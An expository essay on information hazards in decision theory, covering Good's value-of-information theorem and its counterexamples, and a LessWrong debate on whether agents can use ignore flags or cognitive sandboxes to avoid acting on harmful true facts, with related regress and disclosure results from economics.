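# Designing agents that ignore harmful information, and the regress in deciding what to ignore

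## When knowing more makes a decision-maker worse off

Learning a true fact can leave an agent worse off, even if it gives up nothing to learn it. Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person, a firm or a program, should choose when it is unsure of the facts. Most of the field treats information as good to have, because an agent can use a fact where it helps and otherwise act as before. But other people may behave differently because they know what the agent knows, or because they can predict what it will do with the knowledge. The agent may also respond to the fact by dropping a course of action that it had good reason to settle on beforehand.

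An information hazard, as used here, is a true fact that lowers the expected outcome for an agent that learns it. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2011, used it more broadly, for any risk of harm from spreading true information.) One proposed remedy is to build agents that ignore such facts. The usual objection is that the agent must decide which facts to ignore. If it uses the fact itself to decide, the harm comes back, and if it uses only its earlier beliefs, those may be wrong. The strength of this objection depends on how a fact does harm, which this section examines, starting with a proof that learning a fact cannot do harm.

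### Why free information should never hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked those who regard probability as a logical relation between a statement and its evidence why anyone should prefer to bet on a probability based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells his example of a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. On the logical view, each probability is correct relative to its own evidence.

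In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, that an agent offered a free observation should expect to do at least as well by observing before choosing as by choosing straight away. Frank Ramsey had already sketched the result in the 1920s in a manuscript, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, published in 1990. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954.

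The proof is easiest to follow in terms of policies, which are complete rules that assign an action to each thing the agent might learn. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe a punter who can bet $1 at even money on a horse, Red Rum, and can first listen to a tipster for free. Suppose her prior, her probabilities before she hears anything, gives the horse a 50 percent chance of winning. She thinks the tipster is equally likely to favour the horse or not. If he favours it, she will raise its chance to 70 percent, and if he doesn't, she will lower it to 30 percent. Without the tip, the bet is worth nothing to her on average. With it, she bets only if he favours the horse. She therefore bets half the time and gains 40 cents on average when she does, so she expects to gain 20 cents overall. Those 20 cents are the value of information, which is the gain she expects, before learning, from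 being able to choose after learning.

She has four policies to choose from: always bet, never bet, bet only on a good tip, bet only on a bad one. A punter who cannot hear the tip has only "always" and "never". Both of these are still on the longer list, and the best item on a list cannot be worse than the best item on a part of it. In symbols, let u(a, s) be the payoff of action a when the state of the world is s, and let e run over the signals that the agent might receive. Then

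max over a of Σₑ P(e) Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s) ≤ Σₑ P(e) [ max over a of Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s) ]

On the left the agent picks one action to cover every signal. On the right it picks a separate action for each.

The right-hand side is both the value, judged from the prior, of the best policy and the value of what the agent will actually do once it has learned e, since it will then pick the action with the highest expected payoff given e. These two values are equal because a policy's value is a sum of separate terms, one for each signal, and each term depends only on the action the policy assigns to that signal. The agent can therefore wait for the signal, maximise the term for that signal, and still carry out the best policy. Nearly all the failures discussed later occur at this step.

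Good also considered facts that the agent already has. As Torsell recounts, Good treated a person's evidence as a kind of record, and consulting the record as another observation. If looking takes almost no time or effort, the person should keep looking until they have consulted the whole record. By this reasoning, ignoring a known fact makes no more sense than refusing to learn it.

### What the proof takes for granted

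Good's theorem covers a single agent with free information, in a world that does not react to what the agent knows or to what it would do. Information is "free" only if getting it takes no money or time, forgoes no opportunities and has no side effects. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello must keep a match dry until the crucial moment. He lights it early to check that it is dry, which gives him accurate information but uses up the match. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography. If the reader sees a plot summary before choosing, the novel is spoiled and the biography becomes the better remaining choice.

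Hidden costs could explain both cases without challenging the theorem, but another of Schwarz's cases is harder to explain that way. An agent can take a black box or a white one, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she did not. The agent initially thinks these equally likely. If it does not look, it takes the white box, worth $1 on average. If it does look, it concludes that she probably foresaw this and takes the black box, which it had previously valued at 50 cents. (The calculation follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about.) The money in the boxes depends on whether the predictor expected the agent to look, not on the weather.

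Skyrms points out that the agent must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs properly and then choose the best act by its revised beliefs. If someone expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, he has good reason to skip the experiment.

Ahmed and Salow discuss two further conditions and argue that neither is obviously a requirement of reason. One concerns what an observation teaches. Suppose a clock face has no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance fixes the direction only to within one step on either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. Wherever the hand is, her glance supports the wrong answer. If she is offered bets on odd and on even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1, she will decline both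 before looking, but after looking she will always buy the losing one. The example depends on her being unable to tell exactly what her evidence is, since otherwise she could work out the true position. Some philosophers deny that anyone can be unable to tell this.

The other condition concerns attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million, but prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. This pattern, known as the Allais pattern, violates the independence axiom of standard decision theory, under which outcomes that two options share should make no difference to the choice between them. Suppose a number drawn from 1 to 100 settles the prizes, and the chooser is told only whether it exceeds 11 before she chooses. If it does,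 her options are worth the same. If it does not, the two decisions become identical, so in at least one of them she will be willing to take the option she had earlier rejected, and she would therefore rather not be told. Defenders of the axiom reply that this counts against her preferences, and Ahmed and Salow leave the dispute open.

Good's result also fails under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it. In Newcomb's problem, the standard illustration, a predictor has put $1 million in an opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take a transparent box with $1,000 as well. Skyrms lets the agent look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidential reasoner will refuse to look, because he would then take both boxes whatever he saw, and if he is going to take both,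 the opaque box is probably empty.

The problems with the clock and the Allais gambles depend on contested views about perception and risk, so a designer could hope to build an agent that has neither. But an agent cannot remove the problem that predictors pose, however clearly it thinks.

### A coin toss, and a digit of pi

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $1000 if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. The game is played once, and the agent knows the rules.

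Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of $450 (half of −$100 plus half of $1000), while the policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. An agent that could bind itself in advance would commit to paying. But once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100 and gains nothing, because the tails outcome that justified it will not happen.

An updateful agent chooses the action that looks best given everything it has learned. It keeps its $100 on heads, and because the predictor can foresee this, it gets nothing on tails. The agent may also foresee its own refusal and plan for it, but it still expects $0. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, whatever it has learned since, so it hands over the $100 on heads. An agent could also fall between these two, updateless about some facts and updateful about others.

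If the updateful agent had to authorise or refuse the payment without seeing the coin, it would authorise it and expect $450. Seeing the coin therefore has a value of −$450 for this agent, whereas Good's theorem implies a value of at least zero. The theorem's proof fails here because it assumes that the value of a policy can be calculated separately for each observation, but the payoff on tails depends on what the policy prescribes on heads. An agent that maximises within the heads case alone ignores how its choice there affects the tails payoff. With these sums, paying is the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time.

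People disagree about whether it is rational to pay. Someone who thinks rationality concerns only the situation one is actually in will say that the updateful agent does nothing wrong and is merely unlucky to live among people who reward a disposition it lacks. On either view, finding out lowers the agent's expected payoff, as the agent itself would have calculated it beforehand.

The same game can be played with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, with "even" standing for heads and "odd" for tails. To keep the game fair, the predictor must not have picked a digit whose parity she already knew; she could ask the agent to name a position at random before explaining what it is for. An agent that has not calculated the digit should think the two parities equally likely, so the policy of paying is still worth $450. But the digit is a logical fact, so the agent can learn it by calculation,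 without being shown anything. It could harm itself this way before realising that it had anything to lose. An updateful agent that expects this game therefore has a reason not to calculate the digit.

The agent also has reasons to calculate the digit. The digit might help with other mathematics, or a quiz-show host might ask for it. If the agent knew in advance which situations it would face, it could decide to use the digit in the quiz and ignore it in the mugging. Usually it does not know this, and the same dilemma arises for every other fact it might calculate.

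### A player who earns less by knowing more

Nobody expects to face a counterfactual mugging, but ordinary strategic dealings are similar because each party tries to anticipate what the others will do with what they know. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, a management-science paper, explains in its abstract that the difficulty arises because, when one competitor investigates nature, the other competitors, who are also part of the environment, may change their behaviour as a result.

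Liu gives a compact example in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom without knowing the state, and player 2 chooses Left, Middle or Right. When player 2 does not know the state either, she earns 2. When she knows it, and player 1 knows that she does, she earns 1. The following payoffs are one set that produces these results, with player 1's payoff first in each pair.

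| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, Top | 1, 2/3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| State A, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State B, Top | 1, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| State B, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 doesn't know the state, Middle and Right each pay her an average of 1.5 against Bottom (3 or 0, depending on the state) and 0.5 against Top (1 or 0). Left pays more in both cases. Player 1 can count on her playing Left, so he plays Bottom, and each earns 2. If player 2 knows the state, she does best with Right in state A and Middle in state B, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 can work this out, and because Bottom would now pay him nothing, he plays Top, and each earns 1. Player 2 should therefore prefer the game in which she doesn't know the state.

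According to *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), generically every game can have a negative marginal value of information, unless one restricts in advance how the details of the game may change. An outsider can also exploit this effect. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study a "maven" outside a game who has information that matters to the players, and they ask which outcomes he can bring about by choosing what to tell them.

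Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected to how economists had described these cases. The payoffs of 2 and 1 belong to equilibria of two different games, which differ in what player 1 knows about player 2 as well as in what player 2 knows about the state. To isolate the effect of the information, Neyman embedded both situations in one larger game and compared equilibria of that game. He showed that a player cannot end up worse off when only that player's information improves, so learning a fact does no harm of this kind if the other players do not know that the player has learned it.

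Liu's example supports his claim. Suppose player 2 learns the state while player 1 wrongly believes that she hasn't. He plays Bottom as before, she plays Right or Middle according to the state, and she earns 3. Because her learning the state doesn't change what he does, she is in effect a lone decision-maker, and Good's reasoning applies.

Secrecy protects an agent less than it seems to, however. An opponent who can predict how the agent would act on a piece of information doesn't need to know whether the agent has it. The mugger, for example, only needs to know how the agent would act if it had seen the coin. Liu adds a different exception. Some players hold a range of probabilities rather than a single figure, and rate each option by its lowest expected payoff across the range. For them a new fact can widen the range, and Liu describes a game in which such a player prefers to stay uninformed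 even though the opponent would never know whether the player had learned the fact.

### Learning a fact and responding to it

Knowing the state hurt player 2 only because player 1 could tell that her choice would now vary with it. If she had been able to commit publicly to Left, she could have known the state and still earned 2.

An agent responds to a fact when its decision would have been different had the fact been different. It can do this without knowing the fact. Ahmed and Salow imagine a gambler who places her bet through a computer, which she can program to bet one way or the other depending on what the coin is made of, even though she cannot observe this and may never find out. An agent can also know a fact without responding to it. The updateless agent in the coin game sees heads, believes that the coin has landed heads, and pays as it had planned to. An updateless agent can learn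 whatever it likes, but it uses its prior to decide which of its actions should depend on which facts.

Good advises an agent to learn before it acts. Ahmed and Salow recommend instead that it make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever doing so is free. Their advice is almost impossible to fault, because the agent can still choose the policy of doing the same thing whatever the answer is, and so loses no options. Good's theorem follows only with the further assumption that an agent that learns the answer and then chooses will act as it would have if it had picked its policy beforehand. That assumption is false in counterfactual mugging and in Liu's game, and any design for ignoring harmful facts has to make it true.

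The game of Chicken shows the risk when two agents both see that knowing more can make them worse off. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each wants to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is worst for both.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who waits to see what the other does, and then does the opposite, will never crash. But an opponent who knows she drives this way will go straight, getting 1 and leaving her with −1. She would do better if the opponent believed that nothing she saw would change her choice, so she has a reason to commit to going straight before she looks. Based on her prior alone, going straight is the better choice if she thinks there is less than a one in ten chance that the other driver will too. The other driver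 may reason the same way, and then each gains by committing before learning what the other will do. This is called a commitment race. If both start out confident that the other will yield, and both commit for that reason, each loses 10.

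## An ignore flag, and the regress in deciding when to set it

A driver in Chicken who commits before looking protects herself from one harmful fact, but she also gives up any useful information she might have seen. In February 2024 Martín Soto, who works on updateless decision theory, argued on the online forum LessWrong that an agent faces this trade-off with every fact it could learn. The commenter StrivingForLegibility replied that there should be a way to have both, and that a designer should be able to build software that no true fact can harm, whether it learns the fact by observation or by calculation.

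### The proposal

The design comes down to two instructions. If acting on a known fact helps, the agent acts on it. If it doesn't help, the agent acts as if it did not know the fact. StrivingForLegibility would ideally have a proof that an agent following some particular decision theory never assigns a negative value to information. Without such a proof, a designer could build the protection in directly, for instance with an ignore flag. This is a mark on a fact that the agent knows, and while the mark is on, the agent acts in a given situation as if it did not know the fact. (StrivingForLegibility also suggested a cognitive sandbox, a separate process that does the thinking and passes on only harmless facts.)

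Flagging a fact can be better than forgetting it or never learning it, because the flag covers only that fact in one situation. Suppose that a quiz-show host will pay $200 for the parity of the trillionth digit of pi, that the counterfactual mugger will ask the agent to authorise or refuse the $100 payment before she announces the parity, and that the agent thinks it is equally likely to meet the host or the mugger. If the agent never calculates the digit, it guesses in the quiz, for $100 on average, and authorises the payment in the mugging, which is worth $450, so it expects $275 overall. If it calculates the digit and always acts on it, it earns $200 from the host and nothing from the mugger, so it expects $100. If it calculates the digit and flags it for the mugging only, it expects $325.

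StrivingForLegibility agreed with Soto that the hard part is knowing when to ignore a fact. Once the agent has noticed that ignoring would help, the ignoring itself seems easy. For software this is plausible, at least where the designer can trace which steps of a calculation use the fact. (Whether people can do it is another matter, which researchers have tested on judges.)

The proposal also includes a fallback. Whatever an agent learns, it can still do what it would have done without learning it, so even in the worst case learning leaves it no worse off.

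StrivingForLegibility added that an agent has no need to avoid true information. If it calculates that a fact has negative value, it already expects to mishandle that fact. The calculation will show at least one case in which it does so, and the agent can patch its policy for that case, by binding its future self if necessary.

Counterfactual mugging shows how the patch works. Before the toss, an updateful agent calculates that seeing the coin is worth −$450. The whole loss comes from one entry in its policy, refusing to pay on heads. If the agent changes that entry to "pay" and recalculates, seeing the coin is worth $0, and the agent no longer has a reason to look away.

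The method works more generally, as long as other people respond only to the agent's policy. If an agent does worse by acting on a fact than it would have done without knowing the fact, its action must differ from its uninformed action for at least one value of the fact. If it takes the uninformed action in all those cases, it gets the same result as if it didn't know the fact.

But the agent has to do this calculation before it learns the information. Once the coin has landed heads, an updateful agent that compares paying with refusing will see nothing in itself to fix. An agent may also come across a logical fact while thinking about something else, before it has done the calculation. And in a game, an agent must already think about its opponent to estimate how much a fact about that opponent would be worth.

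### Soto's objection

Soto had anticipated this kind of proposal, in which an agent learns everything and then decides which facts to use. Nothing forces the agent to use every fact, but the same problem arises in how it decides. If its procedure for deciding depends on the facts, its behaviour again varies with them, and it loses the benefit of acting as it had planned. If the procedure does not depend on them, the agent is simply updateless. Soto thought this applied equally to the flag and to the sandbox.

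To make the objection exact, let x be what the agent learns, such as heads or tails. Let a₀ be the action it would take without knowing x, and let b(x) be the action with the highest expected payoff given x. A flag is then a rule F that assigns either "use" or "ignore" to each possible x, and the agent behaves as follows:

π(x) = b(x) if F(x) = use
π(x) = a₀ if F(x) = ignore

The flag and the action form one policy, π. A predictor needs only π to know how the agent will treat her. If the agent refuses to pay, it doesn't matter to her whether it has no flag or has one and left it off.

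Suppose the agent chooses F after learning x, by comparing the two actions' expected payoffs given x. By definition, no action has a higher expected payoff given x than b(x), so the agent never has a reason to switch the flag on and play a₀, whatever the fact or the game. By this measure, acting on a known fact never does harm, and the instruction to ignore a fact when acting on it doesn't help has no effect.

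In counterfactual mugging the two ways of making the comparison give these figures:

| Basis of the comparison | Use the fact and refuse | Ignore the fact and pay | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows after seeing heads | $0 | −$100 | Off |
| The agent's prior | $0 | $450 | On |

An agent that follows the first row leaves the flag off in the one case where it needs it on, so before the toss it expects $0, the same as with no flag. An agent that follows the second row pays on heads and expects $450. It decides to pay using the probabilities it held before the toss, and seeing heads doesn't affect the decision. This agent is updateless about the coin, and the flag just implements that.

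The agent can set the flag even after the toss. It could see heads and then do the calculation with its earlier probabilities. The decision depends on which probabilities it uses, and an updateful agent uses its current ones.

This also exposes a gap in the fallback, which protects only an agent that will actually use it. An updateful agent facing the mugger has the $100 and could hand it over, as its ignorant self would have done. But it now calculates that it would get nothing in return, so it doesn't pay. The predictor rewards only an agent that would use the fallback.

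### Adding a second flag

A designer might try to repair the design with a second flag that governs the first. If the second flag is on, the agent ignores the fact when it sets the first flag, so it relies on its prior, switches the first flag on, and pays.

The agent must now decide how to set the second flag. If it uses what it knows after seeing heads, it expects that switching the second flag on will lead it to switch the first one on and pay, for a payoff of −$100, and that leaving the second flag off will lead it to leave the first one off and refuse, for $0. So it leaves both off. If it uses its prior instead, it compares $450 with $0 and switches both on. These are the figures from the table, and they will be the same for a third flag, a fourth or a hundredth, because at every level the agent is choosing between a chain of settings that ends in payment and one that ends in refusal.

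In a finite stack, each flag copies the one above it, so the top flag determines what the agent does. If the agent uses the fact to set the top flag, it refuses to pay, however many flags there are. If it sets the top flag from its prior, it pays, and one flag would have been enough.

A stack with no top doesn't help either. If each flag copies the one above it, the flags can consistently be all on, in which case the agent pays, or all off, in which case it refuses. Nothing in the stack determines which, so the designer would have to choose on some other basis.

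### What the argument leaves standing

Responding to facts is still not harmful in general. StrivingForLegibility gives the example of an agent that should press a red button when it sees a red light and a blue button when it sees a blue one. From its prior, the best policy is to match the button to the light, and after it sees red, the best action is to press red. An updateful agent and an updateless one will do the same thing, because the payoff when the light is red doesn't depend on what the agent would have done if the light had been blue. Good's theorem applies here, so the agent doesn't need an ignore flag.

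Soto agreed that an updateless agent can choose, from its prior, a policy that responds to what it sees, though it can't later change its mind about which such policy is best. He also agreed that a properly built updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information.

His original statement of the dilemma is therefore too strong. He claimed that an agent whose procedure doesn't depend on the facts makes no use of them at all, but a flag that the agent chose from its prior may still be on for some values of a fact and off for others. It may also be off for one fact and on for another closely related to it.

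Suppose, for example, that the mugger's coin lands on one side 95 percent of the time. The agent thinks either side is equally likely to be favoured, and both it and the predictor will learn which side is favoured before the toss. If the agent pays on heads whatever the bias, it expects $450, as it did with a fair coin. If it pays on heads only when the coin favours tails, it expects $945 from a coin that favours tails and nothing from one that favours heads, an average of $472.50. So the agent, judging from its prior, should respond to the bias and ignore the toss. The regress argument gives no reason to reject this kind of flag.

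The argument also doesn't apply to hazards that the agent foresees. The agent that expected either the quiz or the mugging could set its flag for the mugging before it calculated the digit. It didn't need a second flag, because it set the first one without using the digit.

An ignore flag can still keep an agent from correcting a mistaken belief. Suppose the agent begins certain that the coin is fair. It will then rate a flag on the toss alone and a flag on everything about the coin as equally good. If it happens to choose the wider flag, and the coin actually lands heads 95 percent of the time, it will lose $45 a game on average. Even if it sees clear evidence of the bias, the flag will make it ignore that evidence too.

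Soto concluded that only a completely updateless agent can be immune to harmful facts whatever its prior, and he thinks such an agent is undesirable because its earliest beliefs may be badly wrong. He allowed that the problem might be solvable for particular priors, possibly including our own. StrivingForLegibility found the distinction between all priors and particular ones helpful, and they still disagree mostly about how much it matters that the solution isn't general.

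### What the ignorant self would have done

Under the fallback, the agent does what it would have done without the fact. One difficulty is that other people must be able to tell that the agent will do this. In Liu's game, player 2 can know the state and still earn 2, as long as player 1 can tell that she will fall back on Left. If he can't tell, he protects himself by playing Top, and Left earns her only 2/3, which is less than she would have earned by using what she knew.

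The other difficulty is working out what the agent would have done without the information. For a coin toss this is easy, since the agent can store the probabilities it held before the toss and use those. Logical facts are harder, because standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about them. An agent that fully obeys the theory gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows, and the digits of pi follow from the definition of pi. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991), a paper on the limits of rationality, begins with Savage's 1967 remark that someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

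Lipman avoids this by letting an agent treat logically impossible situations as possible. In his example, one action pays $100, and the other pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows the number, so in one sense it has all the information it needs, but it hasn't done the calculation. It therefore gives some probability to each answer, even though one is contradictory. Calculating means finding the contradictory situations and eliminating them. On this account, an agent that ignores a logical fact restores the situation it had eliminated, with its old probability.

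This works if the agent had an earlier probability and recorded it. Suppose instead that the mugger uses the second decimal digit of pi, which is 4 and therefore even. An agent that has always known this digit has no earlier state of mind to return to. To construct one, it would have to set aside everything that implies the digit, such as Archimedes' proof that pi lies between 223/71 and 22/7. It would also have to stop its imagined ignorant self from calculating the digit, which is easy, while allowing it enough arithmetic to work out that paying is worth $450. The designer has to decide how much thinking the ignorant self may do, and different decisions may lead to different actions.

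The answer may even depend on how the problem is presented. Lipman imagines a player with a list of 45,000 strategies, in which the second is better than the first whatever happens. A player who reads the two together will probably notice this and avoid the first. If the better strategy is moved to row 20,000, the player is more likely to choose the bad one. The game is the same, but a player who hasn't worked through all its implications will play it differently. Lipman takes an agent's initial impressions as given and leaves open how they arise from the problem. A designer who relies on the fallback for logical facts needs to know how they arise.

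An agent can avoid the reconstruction if, before it calculates anything, it records what it would do. This is enough for the mugging with the trillionth digit. But the agent can only record choices for situations it has thought of, and in those it could have set a flag beforehand anyway.

### Older regresses in deciding how to decide

Philosophers and economists were discussing a similar regress long before anyone proposed an ignore flag. Smith (1991) asked in *Deciding How to Decide* whether it is a real problem. According to Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, people make every decision in some way, and choosing that way is a further decision, which they must also make in some way. In daily life they stop at some point, and the problem is to explain what makes stopping rational. Lin's answer is roughly that a person may stop once further deliberation no longer looks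 clearly better than acting.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can pick an amount straight away, first pick a method for choosing the amount, or first look for a good way to pick a method. Each description of her problem seems incomplete because it leaves out the options at the next level.

Lipman built a mathematical model of this regress and asked when it settles. He starts with a set of actions and the agent's uncertainty about which is best. He then adds every procedure by which the agent could reduce that uncertainty through computation. The agent will be uncertain about these procedures too, since it may not know how much effort a computation takes or whether its calculator can handle it. So he adds this new uncertainty, then the procedures for reducing it, and so on. Let U(O) be the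 uncertainty that goes with a set of options O, and let D give the options available for resolving some uncertainty. The regress settles if the construction reaches a set for which

O = D(U(O))

At that point the model already contains every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty, together with the uncertainty about each of those ways.

In general, going through levels 0, 1, 2 and so on does not complete the construction. Lipman describes a procedure that first computes something about the lowest level of uncertainty, then something about the next level up, and continues without end. Each numbered level contains only procedures that examine the levels below it, so this procedure belongs to none of them. It becomes available only after all the numbered levels are in place, and it adds new uncertainty.

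The numbered levels are enough if each computation has only finitely many possible results, there is a limit on the number of steps in a procedure, and each computation draws on only finitely many levels of uncertainty. The first condition holds if the agent computes in a language with finitely many words. Lipman finds some of these restrictions artificial, since there is usually time for one more computation.

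Without them, he continues the construction past all the finite levels, using transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to keep counting after an infinite sequence. He proves that the construction always settles eventually, provided there is some ceiling, possibly an infinite one, on how many levels a single computation can draw on. The proof uses a limit on how many histories a procedure can produce. If the language has L words, a procedure can produce at most L different histories of one computation, L² of two, and so on, so the total is at most 1 + L + L² + L³ + …. Because each computation also draws on a limited number of levels, there is always a stage too high for any procedure with that many histories to reach. At that stage no new procedures appear.

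The proof doesn't show how to construct the final set of options. The agent doesn't have to reason through the levels, because the person modelling it does the whole construction. Lipman then assumes that the agent picks the option it perceives as best, arguing that nothing else could explain its choice. Even so, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, and the agent always has some uncertainty left.

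Thorstad doubts that people face anything like these limiting problems, because the problems grow more elaborate with every level, while real decision-makers use simple descriptions. But even if the model is right, it doesn't help with the ignore flag. The older regress arises because thinking takes time and effort, and an agent doesn't know which ways of thinking will be worth it. The regress over flags would arise even for an agent that thought instantly and effortlessly. The problem there is that the levels settle at once on refusing to pay, because every flag that the agent sets after seeing heads comes out the same way.

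An updateful agent facing the mugger meets all of Lipman's conditions. It knows all its options, has no uncertainty about them, and chooses the one it perceives as best. It still expects $0 before the toss. Proving that a fixed point exists would not protect the agent, since the endless stack of flags has two fixed points and one of them is harmful. Lin's question of when to stop also matters less here, because stopping after one flag or after a hundred gives the same result. The result depends only on the basis on which the agent sets the last flag.

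Thorstad proposes judging each level separately. He sees no paradox in saying that a person chose a sensible way of deciding and, as a result, did something irrational. Similarly, one could say that the agent that pays on heads was rational to set the flag from its prior but is irrational to hand over the $100. This may be the right description of the agent, but it doesn't solve the design problem, because the predictor responds to what the agent would do, whether or not doing it is rational.

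An older result comes closer. Thorstad reports that in 2000 the economist Philippe Mongin found that one version of the regress has a solution only if the agent's deliberation procedure is constant, meaning that it returns the same action in every state of the world. Thorstad counts this against the approach, because such a procedure is insensitive to evidence and so usually irrational. The designer of an ignore flag wants this insensitivity for the flagged fact. But if the agent sets the top flag once and for all from its prior, evidence that its prior didn't anticipate can't change the setting, even when that evidence shows that the flag was a mistake.

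## A sandbox that passes on only harmless facts

An ignore flag leaves a harmful fact in the agent's memory and relies on the agent not to act on it. StrivingForLegibility also suggested moving the thinking to a separate process, the cognitive sandbox, to keep such facts away from the part of the agent that acts. Lawyers use a similar arrangement when a separate team reads seized documents and gives prosecutors only the ones they may see.

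### How the sandbox works

When the main agent faces a decision, it starts the sandbox, which works through whatever calculations seem relevant. The sandbox returns only conclusions that are true and useful in the present situation. It returns nothing if it comes across harmful information or if its calculations produce nothing useful. The main agent has instructions to move on without asking why when nothing comes back.

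One clear advantage of the sandbox over the flag is that the designer can change what the main agent knows and leave its way of deciding alone. Once an updateful agent knows that the trillionth digit of pi is even, it will refuse to pay the counterfactual mugger unless something makes it act on its old beliefs. If the sandbox has kept the digit from the agent, the agent will authorise the payment willingly, because authorising is worth $450 by its current beliefs.

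The sandbox can also return different information in different situations. The agent that is equally likely to meet the quiz-show host or the mugger expects $325 if its sandbox returns the parity of the digit for the quiz and nothing for the mugging. It would expect the same amount with a flag.

But the sandbox cannot make the agent forget a fact it has already returned. If the agent meets the host before the mugger, it will already know the parity when it meets the mugger, and only a flag would still help. Soto had mentioned a way around this, which is for the agent to compute the digit for the quiz and then immediately forget it. The agent would also have to forget anything that reveals the digit's parity, such as having won $200 by answering "even".

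### Comparing it with the ignore flag

Soto considered the sandbox equivalent to the flag but more intuitive. In both, a procedure determines whether a fact may affect what the agent does. If that procedure uses the fact, the sandbox fails because of the same regress as the flag.

If the sandbox first works out that the digit is even and then checks whether the main agent would gain by knowing this, it will return the digit, just as an updateful agent leaves its flag off. If it instead uses the agent's prior to make the check, it will return nothing.

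The two designs are not quite identical, though. Let x be the fact, and let b(x) be the best action given x, as before. An agent with a sandbox behaves as follows:

π(x) = b(x) if the sandbox returns x
π(x) = c if the sandbox returns nothing

Here c is the best action for an agent that knows only that nothing came back. In the design with a flag, the second line had a₀ instead, the action the agent would take if it had never looked into the matter. The designs give the same result when c and a₀ are the same, which depends on what the agent can infer from getting no answer.

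In the mugging, only "even" is a hazard, because the agent owes nothing if the digit is odd. A designer who uses a flag can switch it on for "even" and leave it off for "odd", and the agent will still pay when it should. But if a sandbox withholds "even" and returns "odd", the agent will infer from silence that the digit is even and refuse to pay. To do as well as the flag, the sandbox has to withhold "odd" too.

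The instruction not to ask why is meant to prevent this inference. An agent that obeys it will still authorise the payment when only an even digit could have produced the silence. The silence is evidence about the digit, but the agent acts as if it had no such evidence, which means it has put an ignore flag on the silence. Soto's claim holds for this version, since the sandbox works only because it contains a flag. A designer who wants to do without the flag has to make the silence uninformative.

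### What silence gives away

Economists worked out in the early 1980s how much a rational person can infer from silence. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether customers need laws that force sellers to disclose the quality of their goods when lying is already illegal. He considered a monopolist who will never see his customers again, because that seller has the strongest motive to mislead them.

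In his example the monopolist sells boxes that hold 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, and the buyers know that he knows. He may say nothing, or say something vague such as "at least six", but he may not say anything false. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty if the seller says nothing.

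The general proof starts with two sellers whose goods differ in quality but who say the same thing. Buyers will pay them a price between what the two goods are worth. The seller with the better goods would get more if he proved their quality, so he will prove it. The same reasoning applies to any group of sellers who make the same statement, so in the end every seller except the worst gains by speaking. Buyers can work this out without past experience of the seller.

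Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result with a salesman who can conceal any of the data he holds about his product but cannot misreport it. In equilibrium, the buyer treats him with "extreme skepticism" and assumes the worst about anything withheld, so the salesman discloses everything relevant.

Unlike a seller, a sandbox has no interest in misleading the main agent, but this makes the inference easier. Grossman's buyers must work out from the seller's motives when he would keep quiet, whereas the main agent may already know the sandbox's rule, because it is part of the agent's own design. If the sandbox withholds only hazards, the agent can infer directly from its silence that there is a hazard. If several facts would be hazardous, the agent still won't know which one the sandbox found. In the mugging there is only one such fact, so the agent can tell what it is.

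Milgrom's paper also bears on the instruction not to ask why. His game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer resolves to ignore the salesman's reports and the salesman, knowing this, says nothing informative. Milgrom set it aside because he thought it unreasonable for a buyer to ignore even very precise information. So he required the buyer to be updateful, acting in his own interest after every report given what he has learned. His result that silence reveals the worst holds for such buyers. A designer could in principle build an agent that resolves to ignore silence and sticks to it. That agent would not need protection from its own inferences, but it would already have the self-control that the sandbox was supposed to make unnecessary.

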